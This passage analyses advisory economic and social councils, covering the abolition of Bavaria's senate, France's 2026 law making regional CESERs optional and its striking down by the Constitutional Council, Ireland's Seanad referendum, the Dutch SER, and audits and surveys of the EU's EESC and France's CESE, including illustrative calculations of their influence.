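The effects of abolition are easiest to isolate in Bavaria. The same party governed before and after, no crisis forced the decision, and no other German state had a chamber of this kind. However, on the day they voted to abolish the chamber, Bavarians also approved a reform that cut the Landtag from 204 members to 180. Interest groups continued to give their views to ministries and at committee hearings, so much of the advice may have reached the government anyway.

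### France's 2026 law on regional councils

Each French region has an elected council and an advisory assembly of businesses, unions and associations called a CESER, the regional counterpart of the national economic council. CESER de Bretagne's *L'expression de la société civile ne doit pas être facultative* (2026) describes this pairing as part of the regions' original design. Laws passed from 2015 onward gave the CESERs a larger role in evaluating regional policy.

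The CESERs nearly disappeared because of a government bill to reduce red tape for business. The National Assembly voted in April 2025 to keep them. In January 2026, the joint committee that reconciles the two houses' versions made each CESER's existence depend on a vote of its regional council. Guimbretiere and Guivarch (2026) complained about this on behalf of their union in *La CFDT dénonce les attaques faites aux CESER*. The Assembly passed the committee's text on 14 April 2026, and the Senate passed it the next day.

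Accounts then differed on what parliament had done. L'Informateur judiciaire's *Loi de simplification* (2026) reported that regions would be free to keep, change or abolish their CESER. The Assemblée des CESER, the councils' own association, called it abolition in *Suppression des CESER* (2026). Le Mouvement associatif (2026), which represents French non-profit associations, described it as abolition of the councils in every region, with permission to set them up again.

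The French Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026), in the text as adopted, made CESERs (regional economic, social and environmental councils) optional. A new opening sentence in the article on CESERs allowed a regional council to vote to set one up at its president's request, and the drafters added "if it exists" or "when it exists" wherever other laws mention a CESER. "Abolished" therefore goes too far, but a region would have had to vote to have a CESER, rather than vote to get rid of one. The article also gave no rule for CESERs that were already sitting. If a region did nothing, its CESER might have continued or might have lost its legal basis, and it would have taken a court case to find out.

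Left-wing deputies, and separately a group from the centre, took the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before the president signs them. According to Guimbretiere's *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique* (2026), the Council struck out 25 articles on 21 May 2026. It did so under Article 45 of the constitution, which forbids amendments that have no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (2026), a note by research staff at Italy's Corte costituzionale, records that the bill had grown from 28 articles to 84 in parliament. The Council struck out the CESER clause for this reason, as the union confederation CGT's *La décision du Conseil constitutionnel de maintenir les CESER obligatoires* (2026) explains, so the clause never took effect. The rest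 of the bill became law no. 2026-403 on 26 May.

The CESERs are therefore still compulsory in December 2026. The ruling settles how parliament may remove them, but not whether it may. Parliament could put the same sentence into a bill on local government. The CESERs' own association had asked parliament to deal with their reform in a decentralisation law that the prime minister had announced. The national council also has opponents, including two presidential candidates, Édouard Philippe and Marine Le Pen, who want to abolish it (Carbonnet, 2026, *Réconcilier des normes budgétaires et des aspirations populaires*).

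Most of the CESERs' defenders were organisations with seats on them, so their praise should be discounted somewhat. Support from elected politicians carries more weight. According to the CESERs' association, the presidents of the regions, who would have gained the right to do without a CESER, said in March that removing the councils would weaken dialogue with civil society. And 309 members of parliament signed amendments to restore the councils. The savings would have been tiny, since CESERs cost on average about 0.1 per cent of a region's budget (€2 million out of €2 billion in Pays de la Loire).

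Their supporters said much less about what the advice had changed. In its statement, the association calls the CESERs a pillar of local democracy but names no regional decision that one of them improved. Marie-Thérèse Bonneau, president of the Pays de la Loire CESER, conceded that life would go on without it, though the region would lose a unique place for working things out together. Her modest claim is more believable than the larger ones, and it shows why the councils were easy to trade away in a late-night compromise on another subject.

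Guardiancich and Molina recount that several Spanish regions closed their economic and social councils during the debt crisis to save money, arguing that the councils had little effect on policy. Spain's national council survived but lost much of its role because governments passed so much legislation by emergency procedure. Ministers who can declare a matter urgent can legally bypass a mandatory referral.

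### Ireland keeps its senate

Ireland held a referendum on abolishing its senate, the Seanad, on 4 October 2013. Éamon de Valera had abolished an earlier senate, which did not represent vocations, in 1936 after it used its delaying power against his government. His 1937 constitution created the present Seanad, with panels for fields such as agriculture, labour and education. The Seanad can delay legislation only briefly, and the prime minister appoints 11 of its 60 members, which usually gives the government a majority. An elected government thus removed a senate that had obstructed it and designed a weaker one, which fits the prediction about elected houses.

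Ministers could normally control the Seanad, so they had no need to bypass it, and critics questioned its purpose. Enda Kenny, then leader of the opposition, promised in 2009 to abolish it. By 2013 he was prime minister, and his party campaigned for abolition by promising fewer politicians and a saving of €20 million a year, a figure that opponents disputed. Voters kept the Seanad by 51.7 per cent to 48.3, a margin of about 42,500 votes, on a turnout of 39 per cent.

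As in Italy, the ballot did not offer the option many people wanted. The main groups campaigning against abolition asked for a reformed Seanad, so the No vote included people who wanted to change it as well as people who liked it or did not trust the government with a single-house parliament. In 2015 a working group recommended that the public elect a majority of senators. No government has done this, and politicians, mostly local councillors, still choose the members of the vocational panels. The main change since then came after the Supreme Court found the rules for the university seats unconstitutional, when parliament passed a 2024 law giving more graduates a vote for those seats.

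Ireland had another form of functional representation that mattered much more to most people, and it ended without a referendum. From 1987 the government, unions and employers negotiated national agreements on pay and social policy. According to Guardiancich and Molina, a government led by the Fianna Fáil party undermined this bargaining after the 2008 crash, having portrayed the unions as a lobby for overpaid public employees. The pay talks had far more influence than the Seanad, but they lacked its constitutional protection and depended on the government's willingness to continue them.

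### The Dutch council loses its legal right

The Social and Economic Council of the Netherlands (SER) grew out of an arrangement that employers and unions made themselves. During the German occupation, their leaders agreed that they would have to rebuild the economy together, and in 1945 they founded the Labour Foundation, which the government soon accepted as an official adviser. Westlake explains that the SER took over this advisory role in 1950, but the foundation continued to exist. The law required the government to ask for the SER's opinion before taking any important social or economic measure.

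By the early 1990s many Dutch politicians had lost patience with the arrangement, complaining that advice took too long and that employers and unions often could not agree on it. Both groups also helped run the country's sickness and disability insurance, and a parliamentary inquiry in 1993 blamed them for its soaring costs. Employers and unions had sometimes bypassed the SER themselves. They made their best-known deal, the Wassenaar agreement of 1982, in the Labour Foundation, with unions accepting lower wage rises in return for shorter working hours. Parliament ended the duty to consult the SER in 1995.

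The SER kept its influence after losing its legal right to be consulted, while the CNEL faded, which suggests that a council's influence does not come from that right. In 2013 the SER brokered an energy agreement among more than forty organisations, including employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. A 2019 pension agreement that led to a complete overhaul of the Dutch system drew on a SER report. The SER still has about 100 staff and a budget of several million euros.

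One reason may be that cabinets still need the cooperation of employers and unions, who negotiate the pay and pensions of most workers. The Netherlands also nearly always has coalition governments, and a coalition partner who dislikes a plan can insist on sending it to the SER. The CNEL's members could also offer governments much cooperation, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The difference may be that Dutch employers and unions kept using the SER after they had alternatives, perhaps because its experts and staff gave them something the Labour Foundation could not.

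We can't tell from the available figures how much the SER's influence changed. A high share of its reports are unanimous, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Comparing requests before and after 1995 would also need care, because ministers asked different questions once they no longer had to consult the council. Suppose a cabinet had to request 100 opinions and followed 30 of them. Once it can choose, it requests 40, mostly where it expects a useful answer, and follows 25. The share it follows rises from 30 to 62.5 per cent, but the council affects fewer decisions. If the 60 opinions that the cabinet no longer requests include all those it would have strongly disliked, the council's record will look better because ministers have stopped giving it hard cases.

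The Dutch bodies with coercive powers did worse. The SER used to supervise trade boards, mostly in farming and food, that could make rules for their industries and charge every firm a compulsory levy. Many firms resented paying, and parliament abolished the boards from 2015.

### Did the laws get worse?

A before-and-after comparison is most useful for ruling things out. If governments were already ignoring a council ten years before it closed, the closure did not cause its loss of influence. If employers and unions reach agreements at the same rate afterwards, they did not need the council to do so. Italy's agreements of the 1990s show this even without an abolition, because the CNEL existed throughout and nobody used it to reach them.

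The comparison is much worse at showing whether abolition does harm. Governments tend to close councils during a financial crisis or just after taking power, and both affect legislation in many other ways. Most of the abolished bodies had also already lost their influence, so we can learn little from their closure about what would happen if the Netherlands closed the SER. If no damage is visible after such a closure, we can conclude only that an ignored council does not matter.

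The Spanish regions allow a better comparison, because some closed their councils and others did not. Suppose the regions that closed theirs had to amend, within three years, 10 per cent of the laws they passed before the closure and 13 per cent of those they passed afterwards. If the share also rose from 10 to 12 per cent in the regions that kept their councils, because everyone was legislating in a hurry, then at most one point of the three-point rise is due to the closures. Even that estimate could be wrong if the regions that closed their councils were also the ones in the worst financial trouble. If the French clause had survived, it would have allowed a similar comparison among French regions.

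The quality of a law is also hard to measure. To identify poor laws, researchers could count early amendments, defeats in court or rules that officials never manage to apply. But a new majority amends good laws as well as bad ones, and a court can only strike down a law if somebody sues.

Guardiancich and Molina did not try to measure whether legislation got worse where a council closed. The French campaigners gave no figure for what regions would lose, though they had every reason to. In these histories, the claim that abolition makes legislation worse is untested, as is the claim that it does no harm. Bavaria would be the best place to test both, since a researcher could compare the laws the Landtag passed in the ten years before 2000 with those it passed in the ten years after, and with those of a neighbouring state that never had a senate.

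## Audits of what advisory councils produce and when it arrives

Advisory councils spend most years receiving requests, debating drafts and issuing opinions, with no referendum or threat of closure. Auditors have recently counted and dated the opinions of two councils, the EU's economic and social committee (EESC) and France's national council (CESE), and added up the cost of those opinions.

### The EU audit

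The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026) covers the EESC and the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments. The two committees produced 1,372 opinions from 2019 to 2024, 1,015 of them from the EESC. The auditors analysed both committees' records for the whole period and followed a sample of 60 opinions, 30 from each, from assignment to adoption. They also interviewed people in the EU institutions and elsewhere who deal with the committees.

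They concluded that both committees have procedures that support quality, meaning rules on format, drafting and review, which the committees had followed throughout the sample. They did not judge the content of any opinion, and an opinion can follow all these rules and still give poor advice.

About 59 per cent of the EESC's output, or 594 opinions, answered a referral from the European Commission, the Parliament or the Council. The institution was required to consult the EESC in 336 of these cases and chose to in the other 258. Another 11 per cent were exploratory opinions, which an institution requests before it proposes a law, and 26 per cent were own-initiative opinions. An institution that asks voluntarily may want the answer, but it also loses nothing by asking.

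### Arriving before the vote

Parliament usually gives the EESC three months to reply to a referral. The Council, where national governments sit, mostly asks for the opinion as soon as possible. The EESC met the formal deadline for 239 of its 336 mandatory referrals, or 71 per cent.

The committee told the auditors that it cares more about a political deadline, the vote in the parliamentary committee that handles the bill. The auditors divide a bill's passage through Parliament into "landing zones" for advice. The best zone is the early period in which a parliamentary committee appoints a member to steer the bill and holds its first debate. An opinion is still acceptable while members are tabling and discussing amendments, delayed after the parliamentary committee has voted, and late after the full Parliament has voted.

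The auditors left out 55 referrals that followed special procedures or had not yet reached a vote. Of the remaining 281, the EESC delivered its opinion on 237, or 84 per cent, before the parliamentary committee voted. This figure includes both the best and the acceptable zones. Of the twelve sampled referrals that the auditors could place in a zone, six missed the best one, so a good deal of the advice may arrive when members are already writing amendments. The zones are also based only on Parliament's timetable, while the Council negotiates the same bill on its own, so an opinion that is late for one may be in time for the other.

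The auditors' yearly figures for the EESC show how much the record varies.

| Year | Average days from assignment to adoption, all referrals | Mandatory referrals within the formal deadline | Mandatory referrals before the committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 11 |
| 2020 | 91 | 29 of 45 | 21 of 35 |
| 2021 | 103 | 57 of 77 | 54 of 61 |
| 2022 | 108 | 55 of 74 | 53 of 59 |
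| 2023 | 123 | 63 of 89 | 79 of 83 |
| 2024 | 120 | 28 of 39 | 21 of 32 |

The average time the EESC needed for an opinion rose from 97 days to 120, but Parliament's speed seems a likelier reason than slow drafting for opinions missing the vote. The committee delivered only 60 per cent of its opinions before the vote in 2020, when it was quickest, and 95 per cent in 2023, when it was slowest. Parliament passed emergency laws quickly in the first year of the pandemic, and in early 2024 it was trying to finish bills before the European election. An advisory body cannot control Parliament's pace, and it gets the least time in a crisis, when the laws may matter most.

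### Why agreement takes time

A simple majority of the EESC's members can adopt an opinion, but the committee seeks the broadest possible agreement among employers, workers and civil society, a method it calls "dynamic compromise". One member, the rapporteur, drafts the text in a study group with equal numbers from the three sides. One of six subject committees, called sections, debates and votes on the draft before the full EESC does the same at one of its nine plenary meetings a year.

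Suppose employers will accept a bill only with an exemption for small firms, and unions will accept the exemption only with stricter inspections. The study group has to meet again to settle both, and perhaps a third time if consumer groups dislike the result. The rules set no limit on the number of meetings.

Nearly all the extra time since 2019 came before a section adopted the text. That stage grew from an average of 80 days to 101, while the stage from section to plenary grew only from 17 to 19. Some of this time was spent waiting rather than bargaining. In three of the 14 mandatory referrals in the sample, the study group first met more than three months after the assignment, about when Parliament's usual deadline runs out. In one of the three, the first meeting took six months to happen.

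The Committee of the Regions shows that an advisory body can decide by majority vote and still deliver its opinions late. It allows at most two subject-committee meetings per opinion, but it was much slower, taking 207 days on average in 2024, mainly because its plenary meets only five or six times a year.

In urgent cases, one EESC member can draft an opinion and take it straight to the plenary. The committee used fast-track procedures for 86 of its 1,015 opinions. The faster route saves weeks but leaves the three sides little chance to bargain, and their agreement is the main thing the committee can offer that a lobbyist or a single expert cannot.

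### Experts without published criteria

Outside experts helped with 84 per cent of the two committees' opinions, and with 28 of the 30 EESC opinions in the sample. They advise the rapporteur, help write the text and may join meetings with the EU institutions. They receive travel costs and flat allowances but no fee. At the EESC, the rapporteur proposes an expert, who must submit a CV, and the section president appoints them. The committee keeps a register of past experts, but at the time of the audit it had no transparent criteria for choosing them.

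The auditors considered this a risk of bias. They did not assess the content of the opinions, so they could not show that any expert had biased one. The risk is real because the EESC balances its study groups carefully, but a single member picks the person who may help write the first draft. A rapporteur from an employers' federation could bring in a consultant who works for the industry that the bill regulates. That consultant might also be the best-informed person available, and without selection criteria an outsider cannot tell whether the choice was proper. In 11 of the sampled opinions the EESC appointed more than one expert, for example one for the rapporteur and one for a group, which is some safeguard.

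### What the EESC costs

The EESC had 712 staff and a budget of €165 million in 2024, with 72 per cent of the money going on personnel. Dividing the budget by that year's 142 opinions gives about €1.2 million each. The auditors rightly declined to compare costs with the number of opinions because they thought the result would not be meaningful. In 2023, when the Commission's bills gave it more work, the EESC issued 213 opinions, and the same budget would have come to about €0.8 million each. The committee could also halve the figure by issuing twice as many short opinions. Judging whether the money is well spent requires knowing what the opinions changed.

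### Nine matches out of ten

The auditors made one attempt to check whether opinions were reflected in the final law. For ten EESC opinions on mandatory referrals, they used AI tools to compare the Commission's proposal, the EESC's suggested changes and the final law. They found possible matches between the opinion and the law in nine cases, and in eight out of ten for the Committee of the Regions.

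One match concerned a 2022 bill on protected regional names for wine, spirits and food. The EESC opposed the bill's definition of "evocation", the legal term for a product name that calls a protected one to mind, and the final law left the definition out. The EESC also objected to giving several tasks to the EU's Intellectual Property Office, and the final law kept only one of these delegations.

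The auditors stated that such matches cannot by themselves establish cause. Winegrowers, national governments or members of Parliament may have objected to the same clauses. An opinion with many suggestions is also likely to match the law somewhere even if no legislator read it. Suppose each opinion makes 20 suggestions, and each suggestion has an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in the law for reasons unrelated to the EESC. The probability that none appears is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Roughly 88 per cent of opinions would then match the law somewhere, so a match rate of nine out of ten is about what one would expect without any influence from the EESC.

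A better test would compare early opinions with late ones. Between 2019 and 2024, 44 EESC opinions arrived after the parliamentary committee had voted, when they could hardly have affected its text. If early opinions matched the final law much more often than these 44, that would be some evidence of influence. If both matched equally often, the matches would probably be coincidence or the result of the EESC and Parliament hearing from the same interest groups. Researchers should also count the share of suggestions that match, so that an opinion with one match in 20 isn't treated the same as one with 15.

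Proof that a council influenced a law would still not show that the law got better. Dropping the definition of evocation probably helped some producers and hurt others. Someone would have to study its effects in shops and courts to judge whether the change was an improvement.

Several bodies may also claim credit for the same policy. The Committee of the Regions called for a European housing agenda in 2017, and the EESC called for a housing action plan in 2020. The Commission adopted a plan in December 2025, after its president had promised one to deal with a housing crisis. The auditors list both committees as possible contributors, but rising rents might have led the Commission to adopt the plan without either.

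Neither committee checks systematically whether its recommendations reach the law. The EESC has 40 indicators of its activity and performance, but none measures punctuality. It has published one "success stories" report, covering 11 opinions, equal to about 1 per cent of its output over the six years. Because the committee chose these cases as successes, they can show at most that its opinions sometimes have influence.

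The audit team said in The Brussels Times' *Advisory bodies accept audit recommendations to influence EU's decision-making* that the committees influence legislation, though not systematically. This is plausible, but it is a stronger claim than the matches support.

### The committee's reply

The auditors asked the EESC to publish criteria for choosing experts by December 2026 and, by December 2027, to track deadlines automatically and report every year on results as well as output. The committee accepted all of this in its formal reply, *Reactie van het Europees Economisch en Sociaal Comité op het speciaal verslag*. It also described its punctuality as largely positive and said it wanted to start work earlier so that the three sides still have time to agree. It presents the 71 and 84 per cent as figures for its opinions in general, although they cover mandatory referrals, which are a third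 of the total.

The EESC's strongest argument is about measuring impact. It wrote that uptake depends on many things outside its control, that influence may take years of work on a subject, and that it must sometimes disagree with the other institutions. The last point is a good reason for caution about making uptake a target, since the easiest way to raise it is to recommend what the institutions already plan.

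### France's council mostly sets its own agenda

The French government seldom asks the CESE for advice, except on the planning bills that it must submit. Labaronne (2025), in *Rapport d'information relatif à l'activité du Conseil économique, social et environnemental*, counted 27 outside referrals from 2019 to 2024, or 4.5 a year. Of these, 24 came from the government, three from the Senate and none from the National Assembly. From May 2022 to May 2023 the CESE published 29 texts, 27 of them (93 per cent) on its own initiative. The comparable share at the EESC was 26 per cent over six years.

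The treaties require many of the EU's requests, so this gap does not prove that French ministers value advice less than EU officials do. But the EESC also received 258 optional referrals. The gap fits the prediction that governments will mostly ignore advisers whose cooperation they do not need. It also puts the CESE at a disadvantage, since own-initiative opinions tend to have less impact.

The CESE's target is for a quarter of its work to come from government or parliamentary referrals. Labaronne, a deputy who monitors the council's budget for the Assembly's finance committee, found that it met this target only in 2023. He also noticed that the council can raise the share by writing less on its own initiative, since five referrals make up 25 per cent of 20 texts but only 12.5 per cent of 40.

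To show that legislators use its work, the CESE pointed out that deputies had cited it in support of 777 amendments during the parliament that sat from 2022 to 2024. Labaronne replied that deputies had tabled 99,115 amendments, so fewer than 1 per cent mentioned the council. Neither number is a good measure of the council's influence. Most amendments concerned subjects that the CESE had never studied, so the total is too broad a comparison. The 777 include amendments that did not pass, and a deputy may decide on an amendment first and look for a respectable source afterwards.

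### Volume, attendance and cost

The CESE's *Une mandature d'innovations et de solutions* (2026) reports 178 texts and 1,350 recommendations for the five-year term that ended in 2026. The four types of text it lists (88 opinions, 13 resolutions, 7 studies and 12 declarations) add up to only 120, so it is unclear what the other 58 were. Labaronne found that some texts ran to several hundred pages while one declaration had about a hundred words, and argued that only the full opinions show how much serious advice the council gives. By his count, it published about 22 of these a year.

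He thought this was too few for a body of 175 members. About 38 members a year serve as rapporteurs. An average of about 125 members, or 71 per cent, voted on the ten most recent opinions at the time of his report, below the council's own attendance target of 75 to 80 per cent. Ordinary members receive about €2,500 a month after deductions, for meetings taking a little over four days a month. The CESE answered that members also represent it on other bodies and take part in working groups, but Labaronne found that only a minority do.

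State funding for the CESE fell from about €45 million a year until 2024 to €34.4 million in 2025. Roughly €8 million of that drop came from moving former members' pensions to the national pension fund, which did not save taxpayers money. Running costs fell by a little over €2 million. A 2021 reform had already cut the membership from 233 to 175, but the budget and staff numbers hardly changed. The council said it had taken on new work, including organising conventions of citizens chosen by lot.

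Labaronne's inquiry was mostly about management, and he formally interviewed only the council's president and its finance director. He could therefore say a lot about leave, bonuses and attendance, but little about what ministers had done with the advice. Estelle Mercier, a Socialist deputy, made this objection in committee (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 134*, 2025).

The same debate showed why the missing evidence would have been hard to get. Labaronne had asked the CESE whether any of its 15 recommendations on plastic in the oceans had entered an international agreement, but it had no way of measuring this. The Senate had also asked the CESE about child protection, and the council's conclusions agreed closely with those of a parliamentary inquiry. Marianne Maximi, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, said the government had responded to neither. If she is right,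 good advice and parliamentary support were not enough to get a response, and judging the council by how much of its advice was adopted would make this work look like a failure.

France's Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, published a report in July 2025 on the CESE's work from 2019 to 2023. According to the council's response (CESE, 2025), the Court acknowledged its usefulness in public debate and its success in running the convention on the end of life. The Court also noted that referrals are mainly the responsibility of the government and parliament, and it criticized staff management, which the council said it had begun discussing with its employees. This summary comes from the audited body, so it probably gives the praise more room than the Court did. But the point about referrals is fair, because a council cannot make ministers ask it questions.

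### Proposals to abolish the CESE

Several politicians have concluded that the CESE should be abolished. Jean-Louis Masson introduced a bill to do so in the Senate in June 2023, and Philippe Juvin introduced one in the National Assembly in October 2024. Both bills would amend the constitution, which has a separate title for the council. Other members of parliament tried to cut its 2025 budget to zero. In the July debate, a deputy from the far-right National Rally said that Labaronne's findings confirmed his party's view that the council should go, and asked how much the state would save by closing the regional councils too.

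Labaronne wanted the CESE thoroughly reformed, not abolished, and wanted it to do more work on economic subjects. But he also raised the possibility of removing its current members and keeping it only to run citizens' conventions. That would end functional representation at the council, though it would keep its name and building.

Parliament can weaken the CESE by cutting its budget. In November 2025, *Amendement n° II-CF2064* (Kasbarian, Rodwell and colleagues, 2025) proposed taking €5 million, or about 15 per cent, from the €34.1 million planned for 2026, and the finance committee agreed. The committee's vote does not fix the final budget, but such a cut would need far less political effort than a constitutional amendment.

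The CESE defends itself by arguing that compromises between companies, unions and associations help elected politicians make decisions that people will accept, especially when parliament is divided. It also says that by choosing its own subjects it can draw attention to problems the government has overlooked. This is a claim to agenda effectiveness, which a count of referrals would not measure. Labaronne accepted that the members can compromise, since they adopt most opinions unanimously, but he also complained of general statements that anyone could support.

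The CESE has since acted on some of the measurable criticisms made of it. Labaronne had complained that it did not publish its accounts, and its *Rapport d'activité 2025-2026* (2026) contains a balance sheet and an income statement. For the 2026 budget, it set out its position on each article of the finance bill that its earlier work covered, so that legislators could use the advice during the debate. Boursorama's *Le Cese veut articuler temps long et temps court* (2026) describes a plan by Claire Thoury, who became the CESE's president in 2026, to combine long-term studies with quicker opinions.

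Requests from outside may be increasing too. *Le CESE présente sa feuille de route* (Lesueur, 2026) mentions several referrals from the government and parliament in the programme for 2026 and 2027. In September, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu asked the CESE for advice on France's climate adaptation plan (Boursorama, *Lecornu saisit le Cese sur l'adaptation au changement climatique*, 2026). The government wanted to speed up the plan after the summer's heatwaves, so the CESE may have to advise on it while ministers are already carrying it out.

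## Surveys and interviews on whether anyone uses the advice

An audit can show when an opinion reached Parliament, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether anyone there read it. Some have studied the legislators who receive the advice, and others have questioned the councils that give it. The findings from the two groups are rather different.

### Information in exchange for influence

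The main study of those who receive the advice covers the EU's two advisory committees, the EESC and the Committee of the Regions. *Consultative Committees in the European Union* (Panke, Hönnige and Gollub, 2015) combines surveys, interviews and statistical analysis with case studies of three laws. One law opened postal services to competition. Another created the European citizens' initiative, which lets a million people ask the Commission to propose a law. The third let local authorities in different countries set up joint bodies. The project ran from 2010 to 2012 and was funded by the Thyssen foundation, a private German funder, rather than by the committees.

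The study adapts the sender-receiver model, with the committees as senders and the Parliament and the Council as receivers. It examines whether the receivers have any use for what the senders know.

The exchange starts when an institution asks for an opinion on a bill. The committee decides whether to answer and how much work to put in. It then offers legislators information, hoping for some influence over the law in return. They will accept only if they lack the information and have not already made up their minds. If they decline, the committee gets no influence, because it has no vote to withhold.

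According to *Voice Without Vote*, Freie Universität Berlin's summary of the project, the committee is most likely to influence legislators when it quickly produces recommendations that reflect real expertise, and when the legislators have flexible preferences and too few staff to gather that expertise themselves.

Suppose the EESC sends two governments the same paper on the cost of delivering rural post. One has a single official working on the postal bill and no fixed position, so the paper may shape what she asks for. The other employs its own postal economists and has already promised the unions that it will oppose the bill, so it has no use for the paper, however good it is.

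It is hard for a body like the EESC to give fast, expert advice, because its opinions depend on slow bargaining and its members represent interest groups rather than fields of knowledge.

But legislators may want more than information. Schönlau (2017), in *Beyond mere 'consultation'*, explains that the Commission at first looked to the Committee of the Regions mainly for technical feedback on how EU policies worked locally, while some members of the European Parliament hoped its local politicians would add democratic legitimacy. A committee that can add legitimacy has something to offer even a legislator who already knows the facts. The EESC has less legitimacy to offer, because its members hold no elected public mandate and cannot commit the organisations they come from.

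Schönlau, who worked for a political group in the Committee of the Regions when he wrote this, concedes that it is hard to show where the committee's recommendations went directly into EU law. The admission is more credible from an insider than it would be from a critic.

### Many legislators do not know the opinions exist

Panke and colleagues concluded that the committees sometimes get their opinions heard. Hönnige and Panke (2016) then studied the step before influence, whether legislators know what the committees propose. In the cases of the postal law and the citizens' initiative, they found that awareness was rather limited overall because legislators did not always read the opinions.

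Awareness was higher when a committee promoted its position from early on by holding seminars, taking part in hearings and circulating extra information, as well as formally submitting the text.

The postal result is the more worrying one for the EESC. Opening the post to competition affects both employers and unions, so one would expect legislators to be unusually interested in the views of a body made up of both. If awareness was limited even in this case, it was probably no better for most bills.

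The finding about promotion is less certain, because with only two laws we cannot separate the effect of promotion from the effect of the subject. A committee may put more effort into promoting opinions that legislators already want to hear, which would have got more attention anyway. Still, legislators can hardly use advice they haven't heard of, and a seminar is one way to hear of it.

Timing was a problem long before this research. Lodge and Herman describe how, from 1958 to 1972, the Commission consulted the EESC only after making the main choices and drafting its proposals. The Council tended to ask for the EESC's opinion shortly before it wanted to decide, and the treaty let it set a deadline as short as ten days. Both institutions also encouraged separate expert committees, which brought representatives of economic and social groups into policymaking early. An official who had heard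 from an industry through one of those committees had little reason to read the EESC's opinion months later.

Promotion is still uneven. The European Court of Auditors checked a sample of 30 opinions from the Committee of the Regions and found that the committee had promoted 20 in several ways, such as press releases and social media, and five on social media only. It had recorded no communication for the other five. The auditors could not do the same count for the EESC because its workflow system does not record what happens to an opinion after adoption. The EESC therefore cannot check from its own records whether the opinions it promoted did better than those it only sent.

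The EESC's links with the Parliament have improved since the cases Hönnige and Panke studied. In 2024 the two signed a new agreement that provides for regular meetings between their leaders. The EESC also began letting its members draft suggested changes in the Parliament's amendment format, so a legislator can copy them straight into a bill. It has no such agreement with the Council, which decides most laws jointly with the Parliament.

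### Multiplying the steps

An opinion influences a law only if it arrives on time, someone reads it, and it persuades that reader. The chance of all three is the chance that the opinion arrives on time, times the chance that a timely opinion is read, times the chance that a timely opinion persuades someone who reads it.

The auditors found that 84 per cent of the EESC's mandatory opinions arrived before the parliamentary committee voted. There are no comparable figures for how many of those opinions legislators read, or how many of the ones they read change the law. The table uses invented values for illustration, assuming that legislators read 30 per cent of the opinions that arrive in time and that 20 per cent of those they read change something in the law.

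| Case | On time | Read (assumed) | Persuades (assumed) | Influences the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 30% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Every opinion arrives on time | 100% | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Twice as many opinions are read | 84% | 60% | 20% | 10.1% |
| Opinions are twice as persuasive | 84% | 30% | 40% | 10.1% |

At baseline, about 14 of the 281 opinions that the auditors could date would have changed a law. That number would rise to about 17 if every opinion were on time, and to about 28 if readership doubled.

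Meeting every deadline, instead of 84 per cent of them, would multiply the final chance by 1.19 whatever the two invented values are, so it could increase the EESC's influence by at most about a fifth. The research on awareness makes it unlikely that legislators already read and accept most of the advice, so reading and persuasion probably limit influence far more than lateness does. A committee can more easily get its advice read than get it accepted, since acceptance depends partly on whether legislators have already made up their minds.

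The steps affect each other, though. An opinion that arrives on time may be more likely to be read if it comes while a parliamentary committee is still choosing its approach than if it comes just before the vote. If half the punctual opinions are early, and legislators read 40 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, the average is the 30 per cent in the table. Getting all the punctual opinions in early would then raise the final figure from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, even if just as many still missed the vote. That is a larger gain than perfect punctuality brings, and it fits the advice to start promoting early.

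An opinion can have some influence even if most legislators don't know about it, provided the right person does. A few people usually settle the wording of a clause, such as the member who steers the bill through the Parliament. If three people matter and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reading the opinion, the chance that at least one does is about 66 per cent. The other two may still outvote a single persuaded reader.

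The chain also leaves out a step at the start. *The Logic behind Institutionalised Expertise Provision in the EU*, by Alexandrova, Hönnige and Panke, reports that the committees do not always answer when asked, and that their answers range from complete endorsement of a bill to detailed recommendations. A complete endorsement can help the bill's supporters, but it gives nobody a reason to amend the bill. If a fifth of the opinions were complete endorsements, the 5 per cent would fall to 4.

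### What the councils reported in 2017

The widest survey of the institutions that give advice is the 2017 one by AICESIS and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which Guardiancich and Molina analysed. Of 86 institutions, 45 replied: nineteen from Europe, ten from Asia and the Pacific, nine from Africa, five from the Americas and the Caribbean, and two from Arab states. Each was supposed to give a common view in a single questionnaire, so a union's complaint about the employers or the council itself could easily be left out.

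Sixty-five per cent of respondents said social dialogue (talks among governments, employers and unions) had been politically challenged in their country since the financial crisis. Of the 29 that rated the causes, 20 said others saw the results as too slow or not far-reaching enough. Greece's council kept issuing opinions during the debt crisis, but parliament, under pressure from abroad, passed several bills without paying them much attention. The Belgian government often found the process too slow.

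Lack of resources was the most common internal complaint. Thirty of the 41 institutions that answered this question (73 per cent) said it hindered their work, and 13 of them called it crucial. Only 15 of 40 said the same about gaps in their members' and staff's knowledge. Guardiancich and Molina found that shortages of money or knowledge had only a limited relation to how active a council was. They suggest that a council needs money if it does its own research, but much less if it mainly gives employers and unions a place to meet.

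The survey also asked how active the councils had been on four changes affecting work, rated from 0 (none) to 3 (very active). Technology came last with an average of 0.69, behind climate change at 0.94, globalisation at 1.03 and demographic change at 1.22. Within technology, the councils scored 0.62 for giving policy advice and 0.40 for developing an action plan, the lowest score in the comparison. Guardiancich and Molina point out that ageing populations and global trade had been on the agenda for decades, while technology was newer.

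These averages do not show how the activity was spread. A score of 0.62 across 45 institutions could mean that 28 of them gave a little advice on technology, or that nine were very active and nearly all the rest did nothing. The question used online work platforms such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk as its examples, so the answers are weak evidence of how councils would handle artificial intelligence. The scores do suggest that most councils, even when invited to describe their activity, did not claim to be doing much about a major new technology.

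### Political support and the "effective mandate"

Guardiancich and Molina conclude that a council's effect on policy depends most on political support and an effective mandate rather than a merely formal one.

The survey measured this by having each council rate its part in policymaking on changes in the world of work, again from 0 to 3. The average rating was 1.71 for advising on laws and policies, 1.56 for sharing information and 1.19 for negotiating. Each council's effective mandate score was the mean of its three ratings. Councils that reported having competences in this area reported more activity in it.

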